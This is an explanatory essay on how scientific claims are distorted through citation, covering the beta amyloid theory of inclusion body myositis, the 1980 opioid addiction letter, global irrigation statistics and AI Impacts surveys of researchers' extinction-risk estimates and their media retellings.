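The second limit matters more because Greenberg was not a neutral reader. That same year, in *Inclusion Body Myositis*, Greenberg (2009) reviewed research on the disease and described weaknesses in the β amyloid theory and in the reasoning behind its animal models. Two years later, in *Autoantibodies against a 43 KDa Muscle Protein in Inclusion Body Myositis*, Salajegheh, Lam and Greenberg (2011) called the disease autoimmune, meaning that the immune system attacks the patient's own tissue. They reported an antibody in 13 of 25 patients and in none of 40 other people. So the person who decided which papers were critical, and which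 authors had distorted their sources, favoured a rival explanation. Anthony Amato, another Harvard researcher, checked the extraction of text and citations for 17 per cent of the papers, including all those with primary data. The article does not mention anyone else independently classifying the citations.

This most affects the findings on diversion and transmutation, which depend on Greenberg's judgement of whether a sentence exaggerates its source. It does not affect the number of citations each data paper received. Even if he misjudged one of the six critical papers, moving it to the other side would change the 94 to 6 split by at most six points, because all six together had only 6 per cent of the citations. He also published every statement and citation in the supplement, so anyone who suspects him of slanting the result can recode them. And an outsider might never have noticed the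 neglected papers.

### The claim since 2009

Researchers still report β amyloid in patients' muscle, but they now tend to separate questions that the old claim combined. Lilleker, Hodgson and colleagues (2019), in *[18F]Florbetapir positron emission tomography*, used scans with a radioactive tracer to identify amyloid in the muscle of living patients and to tell the disease from a similar one. An earlier preliminary scan study had found a raised tracer signal in only some patients, according to *Diagnostic Value of Muscle [11C] PIB-PET in Inclusion Body Myositis*. *The Role of Muscle Biopsy in the Era of Modern Genomic Medicine*, a review from July 2026, lists amyloid among the typical protein deposits and describes the cause of the disease as unclear. *Alpha‐Synuclein as a Potential Biomarker for Inclusion Body Myositis*, from 2025, names four other accumulating proteins but not β amyloid.

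The idea that amyloid comes first and causes the damage has lost support. The 2015 review's subtitle puts the "inflammatory egg" before the "degenerative chicken". *Emerging therapies in idiopathic inflammatory myopathies*, from October 2025, describes the question as still under debate but points to several lines of evidence that inflammation precedes degeneration. Some of this evidence comes from mice. *Complement activation in immunological neurological disorders* reports that they developed changes specific to the disease after researchers gave them serum from patients with a particular antibody. But drugs that suppress the immune system have not worked, which is a main reason many researchers still suspect a degenerative process as well.

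*APP in the Neuromuscular Junction for the Development of Sarcopenia*, a 2023 review, still makes the argument from models, citing the disease-like changes that follow when muscle overproduces the precursor as a sign that the precursor helps to cause the disease. Greenberg's objection, that the precursor also appears in regenerating muscle in other diseases, applies here as it did to the papers he studied. His study showed that the claim's standing in 2007 rested on far less evidence than a reader of the literature would have supposed. It did not show that the original claim was false, and the later scans support part of it.

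### The same method applied to lung surgery

Researchers have since used versions of Greenberg's method elsewhere, including on figures for water used in irrigation. The closest medical parallel is pulmonary metastasectomy, an operation to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. *Clinical reports of pulmonary metastasectomy for colorectal cancer* (Fiorentino, Vasilakis and Treasure, 2011) started from 51 follow-up studies of 3,504 patients, none with a control group. In these studies, researchers had attributed five-year survival of roughly 30 to 50 per cent to the operation. Its citation network contained 344 publications, 203 of which had only one citation.

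Four of the papers questioned the practice, and surgeons rarely cited them. The Swedish surgeon Åberg had argued in 1980 that the good results came from choosing patients who would have lived longer anyway. Only two of the 51 studies cited his work. Fourteen cited a 1944 lecture by the American surgeon Alfred Blalock, who had mentioned one such patient to show that removing a whole lung was possible. He did not report how the patient fared after recovering from surgery. The lecture's title would not turn up in a search for the operation, so Fiorentino and colleagues think authors passed the reference on to one another, and that Blalock's fame for a later heart operation helped it spread. Britain's National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence had advised that surgery for cancer in the liver or lung could raise five-year survival from near zero to over 30 per cent for a minority of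 patients. Its only reference contained nothing about the lung operation.

In *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer*, Treasure (2014) explains how selection alone could produce the survival rates. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have slow-growing cancer and will live five years with or without surgery. If surgeons recognise the signs and operate on those 50 and 50 others, half of their patients will survive even if the operation does nothing. Modellers used cancer registry records of comparable patients to estimate five-year survival for the groups in two large surgical studies. They estimated 55 and 50 per cent, whereas the studies had reported 40 and 41 per cent. A randomised trial was still recruiting when Treasure wrote. Gelles's 55 per cent was also vulnerable to selection.

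Treasure wrote that his group had confirmed Greenberg's findings on bias, amplification and the turning of hypotheses into fact. The 2011 article is good evidence of citation bias and of one dead-end citation, but it does not count citation paths or trace how any hypothesis came to be treated as fact. The 51 studies did contain data, although the data could not show that the operation worked. Like Greenberg, Treasure was a party to the argument, having challenged the operation in 2007, but in his case two people had classified the citations.

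Both men chose claims they already doubted, so their results are a poor guide to how strong citation bias usually is. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects*, a network analysis of research on the plastics chemical bisphenol A, found that positive studies were about 1.5 times as likely to be cited as negative ones. An earlier meta-analysis of several fields, mostly biomedical, found about the same ratio. In Greenberg's network, the average supportive data paper had more than twenty times as many citations as the average critical one.

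## The 1980 letter on opioid addiction

American doctors were long wary of opioids, the family of painkillers that includes morphine and oxycodone, because they feared patients would become addicted. In the 1990s drug companies and some pain specialists told them the danger was small, citing, among other sources, a letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The letter was only five sentences long, so it was easier to check than the β amyloid claim, which required finding and comparing ten papers with primary data.

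Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published the letter, *Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics*, in January 1980. Jick studied drug safety at Boston University Medical Center, and Porter was his assistant. They reviewed their files on 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic, their word for an opioid. Among patients with no history of addiction, they found four "reasonably well documented" cases of addiction, only one of which they considered major. Two of the patients had taken meperidine, one hydromorphone and one Percodan, a brand that contains oxycodone. Porter and Jick concluded that addiction was rare in medical patients with no history of it, despite the widespread use of narcotics in hospitals.

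### What the count could not show

Four cases in 11,882 patients is about one in 3,000. This rate is approximate, because the four cases exclude people with a history of addiction and the 11,882 may include them. The count of cases depends on what hospital staff noticed and wrote down. According to CBS News, David Juurlink, a drug-safety researcher at the University of Toronto, said that hospital databases in 1980 were too limited to rule out further cases, including any that doctors discovered after patients went home.

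Porter and Jick did not report doses, lengths of treatment or reasons for treatment, and the word "pain" does not appear in the letter. A patient who had a single injection after an operation counted the same as one who took pills for weeks. So doctors could not use the letter to predict what would happen to someone with a bad back who took opioids at home for years. Jick said in 2017 that the letter concerned short treatment in hospital and had no bearing on long-term use outside hospital.

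Porter and Jick's concluding sentence is fairly careful, since it mentions hospitals and limits the claim to patients with no history of addiction. The letter's title does neither, so an author who copied the reference without looking up the letter would have seen only the broader claim.

None of this makes the count wrong. In *The One-Paragraph Letter from 1980 That Fueled the Opioid Crisis* (*The Atlantic*), Zhang (2017) acknowledges that the finding may be useful in hospitals. Like Gelles's study of 80 families, the letter reported a result that held for the people studied, and later writers applied it to others.

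### The citation audit

In June 2017 the same journal published *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*, in which Leung, Macdonald and colleagues (2017) searched for every article that had cited the letter up to 30 March 2017 and found 608. Two reviewers independently judged how each article portrayed the letter's conclusion, using a scheme adapted from an existing one for classifying citations. Becker Medical Library's *Scholarly Publishing Round-up July 2017* (2017) lists the existing scheme's eight categories, which include affirmational citations, which rely on the finding, and negational ones, which dispute it. Having two people judge every article improved on Greenberg's study of β amyloid, in which a second person checked only some of the papers.

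In 439 of the 608 articles (72.2 per cent), the citing authors used the letter as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids. In 491 articles (80.8 per cent), they did not mention that the patients had been in hospital. Either choice could be reasonable on its own. Someone writing about hospital care could fairly cite the letter as evidence that addiction was rare there, and someone dismissing the letter in half a sentence might have no reason to describe the patients. The number of articles that did both is more telling. Leung and colleagues do not report it, but it must be at least 322, because 439 and 491 add up to 322 more than the total. So in more than half of the articles, authors relied on the letter and left out its most important condition, that the patients were in hospital.

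BuzzFeed News' *How 2 Science Papers From The '80s Helped Spark The Opioid Crisis* merged the two percentages and reported that about 80 per cent of the citations had used the letter to justify opioids.

Leung and colleagues also compared the letter's 608 citations with those of other letters. They found 11 others that stood alone instead of replying to an article, all published in the same issue or in the four issues before or after it. Those letters had a median of 11 citations, so Porter and Jick's letter had about 55 times the median.

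Citations of the letter rose sharply after Purdue Pharma introduced OxyContin, a long-acting form of oxycodone. Leung and colleagues date the introduction to 1995. In the Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale*, the journalist Tara Haelle puts the drug's arrival on the market in 1996 and notes that citations more than doubled that year.

Leung and colleagues counted articles that cited the letter directly, so their study cannot show how many of the citing authors had read it. Andrew Kolodny, an opioid researcher at Brandeis University, told BuzzFeed News that people who had never read the letter were citing it. Mark Sullivan, a pain specialist at the University of Washington, blamed the journal's prestige and the difficulty of getting a paper copy from a medical library before journals went online. His explanation fits the 1980s and much of the 1990s, but by the 2000s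 the letter was much easier to find.

### How "rare" became "no risk"

Leung and colleagues collected examples of the worst citations in an appendix, and Haelle reprints several. A 1994 article treated the letter as a study of pain in cancer patients. A 1998 article said, "This pain population with no abuse history is literally at no risk for addiction," which the letter contradicts because it reports four cases of addiction. In 2001 one author complained that doctors were ignoring "solid data on the low risk of addiction" in favour of anecdotes. The letter was better evidence than an anecdote, but it was a count from hospital files and did not describe how staff had identified addiction.

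Some authors repeated the numbers exactly but still changed the claim. Haelle quotes an article on morphine for cancer patients, which states that "medical opioid addiction is very rare" and that only four of Porter and Jick's 11,882 cases had shown psychological dependency. The figures are right, but the article omits the hospital setting and the limited record-keeping, and calls the letter a "study". (Haelle dates the article to 2014, whereas The Cullman Times' *How the opioid crisis traces back to a five-sentence scholarly letter* (2017) dates the same words about rarity to 2002.) CBS News quotes another citation that refers to the letter as "studies".

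According to the encyclopaedia article *Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics*, named after the letter, *Scientific American* described the letter as "an extensive study" in 1990 and *Time* called it a "landmark study" in 2001. The article also reports that Purdue trained its sales staff to tell doctors that the risk of addiction was "less than one percent".

The letter's rate, about 0.03 per cent, is far below the one per cent in the slogan, so a salesman could have presented the letter as proof without altering the number. He only had to show it to a doctor who was thinking of patients with chronic pain. A fact-checker who compared the slogan with the letter would have found that the figures were consistent.

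In *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers* (NPR Illinois, 2017), Jick said that the letter had been almost inconsequential when it appeared and that companies began to use it in advertising only years later. None of them had asked him about it. He said they had used it to conclude that their drugs were not addictive, which he and Porter had never suggested. He would not have published the letter, he said, if he had known what would follow. He also told The Associated Press, as CBS News reported, that he had testified for the government in a lawsuit over the marketing of pain drugs.

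### Did the letter change how doctors prescribed?

Leung and colleagues wrote that they believed the citations "contributed to the North American opioid crisis" by calming prescribers' fears about long-term treatment. Juurlink, who led the work, went further in the CBS News story, saying "It's difficult to overstate the role of this letter". The BBC's *Opioid crisis* then reported that the Canadian researchers had "traced the origins of the opioid crisis to one letter". Greenberg would call this change from belief to fact transmutation.

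Journalists also got other details wrong. CBS News wrote that doctors had given powerful pain drugs to nearly 40,000 patients, but that is the number Porter and Jick monitored, more than three times the number who received the drugs. The mistake lowers the apparent addiction rate to about one in 10,000, below the rate in the letter. Inverse wrote that the letter was about patients with chronic pain, which is the misreading that Leung and colleagues had set out to document. These journalists were not selling a drug, and most of them were warning readers about bad citations.

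In the *BMJ* editorial *Limited evidence, faulty reasoning, and potential for a global opioid crisis*, Becker and Fiellin (2017) thought it unlikely that the letter alone had a profound effect on care. They treated it as a symbol of how drug companies and others had influenced medicine. Haelle also pointed out that much of the blame placed on the letter is supposition, since an addiction crisis has more than one cause.

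The citation count cannot settle this, because it measures how often journal articles cited the letter, not what doctors read or prescribed. Citations and prescriptions could have risen together without one causing the other. If companies were promoting opioids and doctors were prescribing more of them, researchers would have written more articles about opioids, and any convenient reference on addiction would have gained citations. The 11 comparison letters don't rule this out. They show how often a typical letter from 1980 was cited, but they were not chosen because they concerned opioids. The share of all articles on opioid treatment that cited the letter each year would have been a better comparison.

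The timing also gives some reason to think that the push for opioids came before the rise in citations. The letter had been in print for about sixteen years when its citations doubled. Most articles published in 1996 were probably written before OxyContin's salespeople had much time to work, but a wider campaign was already under way. In 1995 the American Pain Society began urging doctors to treat pain as the "fifth vital sign", alongside measurements such as pulse and temperature. Kolodny told BuzzFeed News that nobody would have paid attention to the letter until people began pressing for changes in prescribing, and that they then dug it up.

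Even without Porter and Jick's letter, companies would have had other weak evidence to cite. A 1986 paper by Russell Portenoy and Kathleen Foley described 38 patients who had taken opioids for pain not caused by cancer. It has also been cited more than 500 times, according to *Shifting interpretations in evidence and guidance in pain and opioids research*. Another example is "pseudoaddiction", a 1989 term for drug-seeking caused by under-treated pain. In *Pseudoaddiction*, Greene and Chambers (2015) found 224 articles that discussed the idea by 2014. Only 18 of them added to it or questioned it, on anecdotal or theoretical grounds, and none tested it empirically.

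The best evidence that the letter mattered comes from marketing. Sales representatives could describe it to doctors who never read journals, and no citation index would record those conversations, so the 608 citations might understate its influence. Purdue also funded more than 20,000 educational programmes for doctors, according to BuzzFeed News. In 2007 the company and three senior executives pleaded guilty to federal charges that they had misled regulators, doctors and patients about OxyContin's addictiveness. The pleas are strong evidence that false reassurance was part of the sales effort, but they don't show how much of it depended on this letter. The letter probably made the sales pitch more convincing, though nobody has measured by how much.

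The deaths are not in doubt. Leung and colleagues cite more than 183,000 in the United States from prescription opioids between 1999 and 2015.

### The editor's note

When the journal published the audit, its editors also attached a note to the 1980 letter online. In the note, which links to the audit, they wrote that readers should know, "for reasons of public health", that people had "heavily and uncritically cited" the letter as evidence that addiction is rare with opioid therapy. Becker and Fiellin called the step unprecedented, and Retraction Watch, in *NEJM issues unusual warning for readers about 1980 letter on opioid addiction*, said its writers had never seen this type of note before.

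BuzzFeed News described the note as a correction, but the editors did not correct or withdraw anything in the letter. They had no obvious reason to, since the fault lay with the people citing it. The note could have been clearer, though. Leung and colleagues had written that authors used the letter as evidence about *long-term* opioid therapy, but the editors left out "long-term". They also did not mention that the patients were in hospital, so readers have to follow the link to learn what went wrong. Jeffrey Drazen, the journal's top editor, made the point less clear still. He said in the CBS News story that people had used the letter to suggest that patients would not become addicted if they received opioids in hospital, when the main complaint was that people had applied it to patients outside hospital.

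A note attached to the letter also won't reach authors who copy the reference from another article without opening the letter, and according to Kolodny, much of the trouble spread through such copying.

It is hard to say whether the note has worked. Affirmational citations had already become much less common before 2017, according to Leung and colleagues. Zhang attributes the wider fall in citations to doctors seeing for themselves how addictive the drugs are. Nobody appears to have published a count that continues past March 2017. Any fall since then could just be a continuation of the earlier trend, and total citations could rise even if the misuse has stopped, because people now cite the letter as an example of miscitation. The same thing happened to Portenoy and Foley's paper. From 2004 onwards, authors who cited it increasingly discussed the harm from opioids, and many blamed the paper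 for it.

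## The 40 and 70 per cent irrigation figures

Papers on farming and water often open with the claim that irrigation produces 40 per cent of the world's crops and takes 70 per cent of the fresh water that people withdraw from rivers, lakes and aquifers. *A Deep Learning Approach to Mapping Irrigation* (2021), for example, cites the FAO for the 40 per cent figure in its introduction. The developers of CLM4.5, a computer model of the land surface, used the 70 per cent figure as an input in calculating how moist irrigated soil should be. The World Bank has used the same figure to argue that irrigation will have to give up water to cities and industry.

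In *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025) asked where the two numbers came from and whether the available data support them. The earlier audits of the β amyloid claim and the opioid letter covered only citations.

### 3,693 documents

The researchers searched Dimensions, a database that covers the full text of many publications, for words such as "irrigation", "global", "water" and "70" within 25 words of each other. They read the results and found the food claim in only 616 of 3,090 candidates, compared with 2,548 of 3,734 for the water claim. They then added every source these documents cited for the number, and the sources those sources cited. This gave them 3,693 documents from 1966 to 2024, of which 768 concerned food and 2,925 concerned water. The two sets share only 4 per cent of their documents, although people often quote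 the two figures together.

Puy and colleagues sorted the documents by the support they gave for the number. Some produced data, some cited another document, and some gave no source. Others had been cited for the number but did not contain it. The researchers also recorded whether each document gave the number as a fact, an approximation, an upper or lower limit, or part of a range. Then they linked the documents by their citations, as Greenberg had done.

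### Where the citations lead

About 30 per cent of the documents in each network are endpoints, where a chain of references stops. Only about 1.5 per cent of these endpoints contain data, which is three or four documents on food and about 13 on water. The hundreds of others could be mistaken for independent confirmations.

In the food network, 40 per cent of citation paths end in a document that does not contain the number, and another 40 per cent end in one that states it without data or a source. For water, each share is 30 per cent. Together, these shares give the paper's main result, that 60 to 80 per cent of paths lead to no evidence. At least six documents cite the United Nations' 2014 World Water Development Report for the 40 per cent figure, but the report does not contain it.

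The headline result is less exact than it looks. According to the formula in the paper's methods section, the researchers divided the number of documents with a path to a bad endpoint by the total number in the network. This gives a share of documents, not of paths, and a document that cites one source of each bad kind counts twice. Endpoints cite no source for the number, so if they make up 30 per cent of the network, at most about 70 per cent of documents can lead to one. If the researchers used the formula as printed, the 80 per cent for food must include some double counting. They also could not obtain the documents at the end of 11 per cent of paths, and some of those documents may contain data or be dead ends. The scarcity of data among the endpoints does not depend on the formula.

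The irrigation claims spread differently from the β amyloid claim, for which nearly all citation paths ran through a few reviews. The food network has 660 citations for more than 760 documents, so most chains are short, and no small group of reviews dominates. The worst case is a paper that cites 23 sources for the 70 per cent figure. Eight of them do not contain the figure, two give no source for it, and 39 citation paths from the paper never reach data.

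Puy and colleagues conclude that journal articles, books and other scientific publications did most of the amplifying, because policy documents rarely cite a source for either number. This conclusion follows partly from their index, which counts the citation paths that start from a document. A policy report that states the number without a reference therefore scores zero, however many researchers cite the report.

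### A forecast about grain

The earliest document with data behind the 40 per cent figure is a book on world water resources by M. I. L'vovich, published in Russian in 1974 and in English in 1979. He estimated that irrigation would need to supply 40 per cent of the world's grain in 2000, based on assumptions about land use, yields and the balance between grain and other crops. People now quote this forecast of need as a measured share of all crops.

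There isn't enough evidence to conclude that the modern figure is simply L'vovich's forecast with the conditions removed. Only one document in the network cites him, so Puy and colleagues think he probably played a minor part. Most of the oldest texts cited for the two claims, from 1966 to 1985, either lack the number or give no source for it.

The 70 per cent figure is better founded, because people had calculated it, though later authors mostly failed to cite their work. The World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, supported the figure in 1992 with national statistics from French, American and Soviet agencies. Between 1974 and 1990 other writers had reached roughly 70 per cent by adding up water use by sector, but nobody in the network cites them.

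### What changed in the retelling

Some authors stated the figures more precisely than their sources did. "Approximately 70%" became "70%", and "up to 40%" became "40%". One article on irrigation districts put irrigated agriculture's share of global food production at 40 per cent, citing a paper that gave 40 to 45 per cent. Another writer presented an upper limit as a lower limit.

This sharpening, which Greenberg called transmutation, affects 9 per cent of the citation paths. In about 8 per cent, an author hedged a number that the source had stated flatly. Together these make up about one path in six, although the paper gives one in seven. Authors softened the numbers almost as often as they sharpened them, and careless copying would explain both, so there is little sign here of the steady movement towards certainty that Greenberg described.

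Other authors changed what the number measured. One paper reported that irrigation accounted for 40 per cent of the calories the world produces, and a later paper cited it for the claim that irrigation accounted for 40 per cent of global food production, a broader term that can include livestock. Puy and colleagues compare this to a 2017 headline that 100 companies were responsible for 71 per cent of global emissions. The original study had counted only emissions from fossil fuels and cement, leaving out farming and land use.

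The usual mistake with the water claim was to confuse withdrawal with consumption. Withdrawal is the water people take from a river or aquifer, including water that later drains back. Consumption is the part that does not return, mainly because it evaporates from the soil or through plants. According to the United Nations (2026), people withdraw about 4,000 cubic kilometres of water a year, and agriculture accounts for 72 per cent of it, or roughly 2,900. FAO's *The State of the World's Land and Water Resources* (2025) puts evaporation from irrigated land, including through plants, at 1,285 cubic kilometres. That figure includes rainwater, but it is still less than half of what farming withdrew.

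If irrigation withdraws 70 per cent of the water, much of it may still flow on to other users, but if irrigation *consumes* 70 per cent, many river basins probably have little to spare. The 70 per cent figure is also wrong for consumption. *A Deep Learning Approach to Mapping Irrigation* puts irrigation's share at 85 to 90 per cent. Experts make similar substitutions. Pérez-Blanco (2021) examines the belief that modern irrigation technology frees up water for other uses, which the paper calls a "zombie idea". Its introduction gives agriculture 70 per cent of "water demand", which could mean either withdrawal or consumption.

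### The trusted database

The most cited source for both claims is Aquastat, the FAO's database on water and agriculture, which receives about 5 per cent of all direct citations. The FAO created it in 1994, long after both claims had begun to circulate. Nobody in the network cites it for the water claim before 2003 or for the food claim before 2012. Authors seem to have cited a respected source for numbers that were already familiar. Of the ten most cited sources, only Aquastat and FAOSTAT, the FAO's general statistical database, provide any data.

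Aquastat's data on irrigated grain cover only Somalia in 1984, seven countries in 1990 and 47 from 1995 onwards, with none in Europe or the Americas. The FAO imputed almost all the values, filling gaps from other years instead of measuring or modelling them, and has carried the same ones forward since 1995. The average across these countries is about 40 per cent, so an author who looked it up would find the familiar number and might see no reason to check further. But that average cannot represent the world's grain, because it leaves out countries such as the United States, Brazil and France.

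The water data are better. The ordinary average and the median across countries are both far from 70 per cent, and only an average weighted towards the countries that use the most water comes close. Puy and colleagues take this as a reason not to treat 70 per cent as a global summary. That seems too strict, because farming's share of the world's withdrawals is by definition an average weighted by how much water each country withdraws. Their objection does apply to using 70 per cent for a typical country. The United Nations puts agriculture's share of water use at about 90 per cent in low-income countries and 44 per cent in high-income ones.

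### Recalculating both figures

The numbers might still have good support outside the chain of citations. To check, Puy and colleagues gathered the available estimates and ran many simulations, each with a different combination of plausible inputs. If 40 and 70 per cent were well supported, most of the simulations should have produced figures close to them.

Irrigation's share of food production is the irrigated area multiplied by its yield, divided by total output from irrigated and rain-fed land. Published estimates range from 295 million to 400 million hectares for irrigated land and from 700 million to 1,600 million for rain-fed land. If irrigated land covers 350 million hectares and yields 4.5 tonnes of wheat per hectare, while rain-fed land yields 3.5 tonnes, irrigation's share is 39 per cent with the smallest rain-fed area and 22 per cent with the largest. Uncertainty about the rain-fed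 area accounts for almost 80 per cent of the variation in the results.

| | Food claim | Water claim |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar figure | 40% | 70% |
| Full range of simulations | 18–50% | 45–90% |
| Middle 95 per cent of simulations | 23–44% | 70–85% |
| Simulations within five points of the familiar figure | 30% | 25% |

Four out of five food simulations came out below the familiar 40 per cent, but they can't show that this figure is too high for all crops. The calculation covers only wheat and maize, leaving out rice, much of which farmers grow in flooded fields, and the vegetables and fruit that often need irrigation. The formula also has no term for the second harvest that irrigation can make possible within a year. All of these omissions probably lower irrigation's calculated share.

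For water, the researchers took the lowest and highest estimates of irrigation, industrial and domestic withdrawals in each of 140 countries, picked values between them at random, and added up the results. The familiar 70 per cent is at the low end of the likely values. Nearly three-quarters of the simulations must have come out above 75 per cent, since only a quarter fell between 65 and 75 and very few fell below 70. Most of the people who repeated the figure had no good source for it, but it was still roughly right, or a little low.

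Both numbers were so poorly cited that an audit alone could easily have led readers to think both were wrong. Recalculating them without an audit would not have revealed the citation habits, because 70 per cent would have looked acceptable.

Puy and colleagues combine the extremes of the two ranges into four scenarios, from one in which irrigation matters little to one in which it feeds much of the world but uses a great deal of water. They say that available data support all four. The scenarios are possible, but they aren't equally likely, because two of them require irrigation to take only about 45 per cent of withdrawals, and fewer than one simulation in forty fell below 70 per cent.

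The researchers do have reason to think the real uncertainty is wider than their ranges. The water models they used all rely on one FAO map of irrigated land, although at least four others exist and can differ from it a hundredfold for the same patch of ground. Because the models share this map, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. *Global irrigation modelling relies more on pragmatic than empirical assumptions*, by Linga, Aguiló-Rivera and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, makes a related criticism of how the models simulate irrigation.

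Puy had already taken a side on this subject. Puy, Sheikholeslami and colleagues called the models' results "unduly precise" in *The delusive accuracy of global irrigation water withdrawal estimates*. In *Smoke and mirrors in water modelling*, a set of conference slides, Puy (2025) asked whether fifty years of research had narrowed the estimates. The answer changed with the year he examined and the way he measured uncertainty, and he settled on "probably not". His group's recommendation that policymakers rely less on global numbers and more on local knowledge reflects these views as well as the audit.

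### New figures since the paper

No one appears to have published a reply to Puy and colleagues. The FAO has published a new estimate that irrigated land made up 22.5 per cent of the world's cropland in 2022 and produced 48 per cent of all crops by *value*. This is probably not a response, because the FAO took the data from its own databases in February and April 2025, months before Puy and colleagues' paper came out.

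The FAO gives the figures behind this estimate. Irrigated yields are 76 per cent higher than rain-fed ones, farmers harvest irrigated land 25 per cent more often, and what they grow there is worth 45 per cent more. Multiplied together, these make irrigated land about 3.2 times as productive. Without the difference in value, the ratio is 2.2 and irrigation's share falls from 48 to about 39 per cent. So the FAO's figures imply a share by quantity close to the old 40 per cent. This is only modest support, since the estimate depends partly on Aquastat and the FAO says that global statistics on irrigated production are "scarce".

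The corrected range is already being stated without some of its conditions. Puy's slides give 18 to 50 per cent as irrigation's share of "all crops", and the paper's abstract applies the range to global crop production, although the simulations covered wheat and maize. The University of Birmingham's press release about the paper, *Widely cited stat on global water and food security 'hearsay'*, says that 1.5 per cent of the documents citing the figures contain original data. The paper says this of the documents that were cited as sources for the figures.

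The 70 per cent figure remains in use. Down To Earth's *Water bankruptcy* (2026), an article on a United Nations University report from January, gives agriculture "roughly 70 per cent" of withdrawals, which is a fair summary of the evidence. For its 72 per cent figure, the United Nations' 2026 fact sheet cites the organisation's own 2025 report. That report, in the text on ReliefWeb, a UN information service, attributes the number to estimates from 2021. FAO's *Irrigation management*, a web page for general readers, repeats the new 48 per cent figure and keeps the word "value", but gives no source.

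## What surveys of AI researchers found about extinction, and how the results were retold

In 2023 many people heard that half of AI researchers thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction. This claim is easier to trace than the irrigation figures because it comes from a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which published its questions and sample sizes. The 10 per cent is a real result, as was Porter and Jick's count of four addicted patients, so the things to check are who gave that answer and what they were asked. Like any probability obtained by asking people, it measures only what they believed.

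### The 2022 survey

Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, ran similar surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports on the 2022 and 2023 rounds. In the summer of 2022 the team contacted a random half of the researchers who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. Of those contacted, 738 people, or 17 per cent, took part.

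One question concerned "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that such machines would exist one day and divide 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects on humanity, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Among the 559 people who answered, the median probability of an extremely bad effect was 5 per cent, and 48 per cent gave it at least 10 per cent.

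Two smaller groups, chosen at random, each answered a more direct question about the likelihood of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median estimate was 5 per cent among the 149 people asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause this, and 10 per cent among the 162 asked how likely it was to result from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".

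A median of 10 per cent means that at least half of the group, here at least 81 people, gave 10 per cent or more.

### From 162 people to "half of AI researchers"

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit critical of the technology industry, made the result famous in a March 2023 talk called "The AI Dilemma". They said that half of AI researchers believed there was a 10 per cent or greater chance of humans going extinct because of our inability to control AI. They kept the cause specified in the question but left out disempowerment, and they generalised from 162 respondents to AI researchers as a whole.

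Later that month Harris and Raskin wrote an essay for *The New York Times* with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. They restored the words about disempowerment, in brackets, but attributed the danger to future AI systems without mentioning a failure of control. They also wrote that the survey had covered more than 700 people, so a reader would assume that over 350 had given this answer. The essay was more faithful than the talk about the outcome and less faithful about the cause, so the retellings did not become steadily less accurate.

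That spring, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell fact-checked the claim and pointed out how few people had answered the question behind it. She was right that the number was small, but the 162 people were randomly selected from the respondents, unlike Gelles's 80 families, so their answers should match those of the other respondents to within about eight percentage points.

Harris, Raskin and Harari could have cited the broader question, which had more than three times as many answers as the one they used. Of the 559 people who answered it, 48 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, which a newspaper could round to half. The claim would then have had to say "extremely bad" instead of "extinction" and include the assumption that machines will one day outperform people at everything.

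Only 536 of the 738 respondents to the 2022 survey (73 per cent) finished it, another weakness that is often overlooked in the debate over the 162. If people who thought the risk was tiny were more likely to give up, the remaining answers would be too high. But even if all 179 respondents who did not answer the broader question would have given less than 10 per cent, which is an extreme assumption, the share giving 10 per cent or more would still be about 36 per cent, down from 48.

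### The 2023 survey

In October 2023 Grace's team invited authors from six conferences and journals instead of two. The team found email addresses for 20,066 people, and about 1,600 of the invitations bounced. Of the rest, 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15 per cent. This time 95 per cent of participants finished the survey. The team added a version of the direct question with a time limit of 100 years, and each participant received one of the three versions at random.

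| Question | Answers, 2022 | Median, 2022 | Answers, 2023 | Median, 2023 | Gave 10% or more, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effect of machines that outperform people at every task | 559 | 5% | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 149 | 5% | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 162 | 10% | 661 | 10% | 51% |
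| AI advances cause it within 100 years | not included | – | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The median in the third row is twice the median in the second. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Most of this apparent doubling arises because people tend to choose round numbers such as 5 and 10, so the median jumps from one to the other once half the group answers at least 10. In 2023, 47 per cent did so for the general question and 51 per cent for the one about control. A four-point gap between groups of this size could be due to chance.

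Whether a headline gives 5 or 10 per cent depends on a small difference between two groups of people. "Between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least 10 per cent" is harder to remember but is a more stable description of the answers.

Grace and colleagues are not quite consistent about this range. Their abstract says "at least a 10% chance", while the main text says "greater than 10%" for the three direct questions. The abstract must be right, because if 51 per cent of the third group had given more than 10 per cent, its median would have been above 10. The slip also reached the public when DailyAI, a small news site, reproduced a January 2024 post by AI Impacts saying that about a third to a half of respondents gave "over 10%". Because so many people chose exactly 10, the two wordings could give quite different shares.

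### How the news reported 5 per cent

Many journalists who reported the 2023 results in the first weeks of January 2024 shortened the outcome to extinction. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* opens with a 5 per cent chance that AI will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". That combines the answer to one question with the wording of another, since the median for the question about control was 10 per cent. IT Brew (2024) called the 5 per cent an average, which most readers take to be the mean. The mean for the broader question was 9 per cent, because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities.

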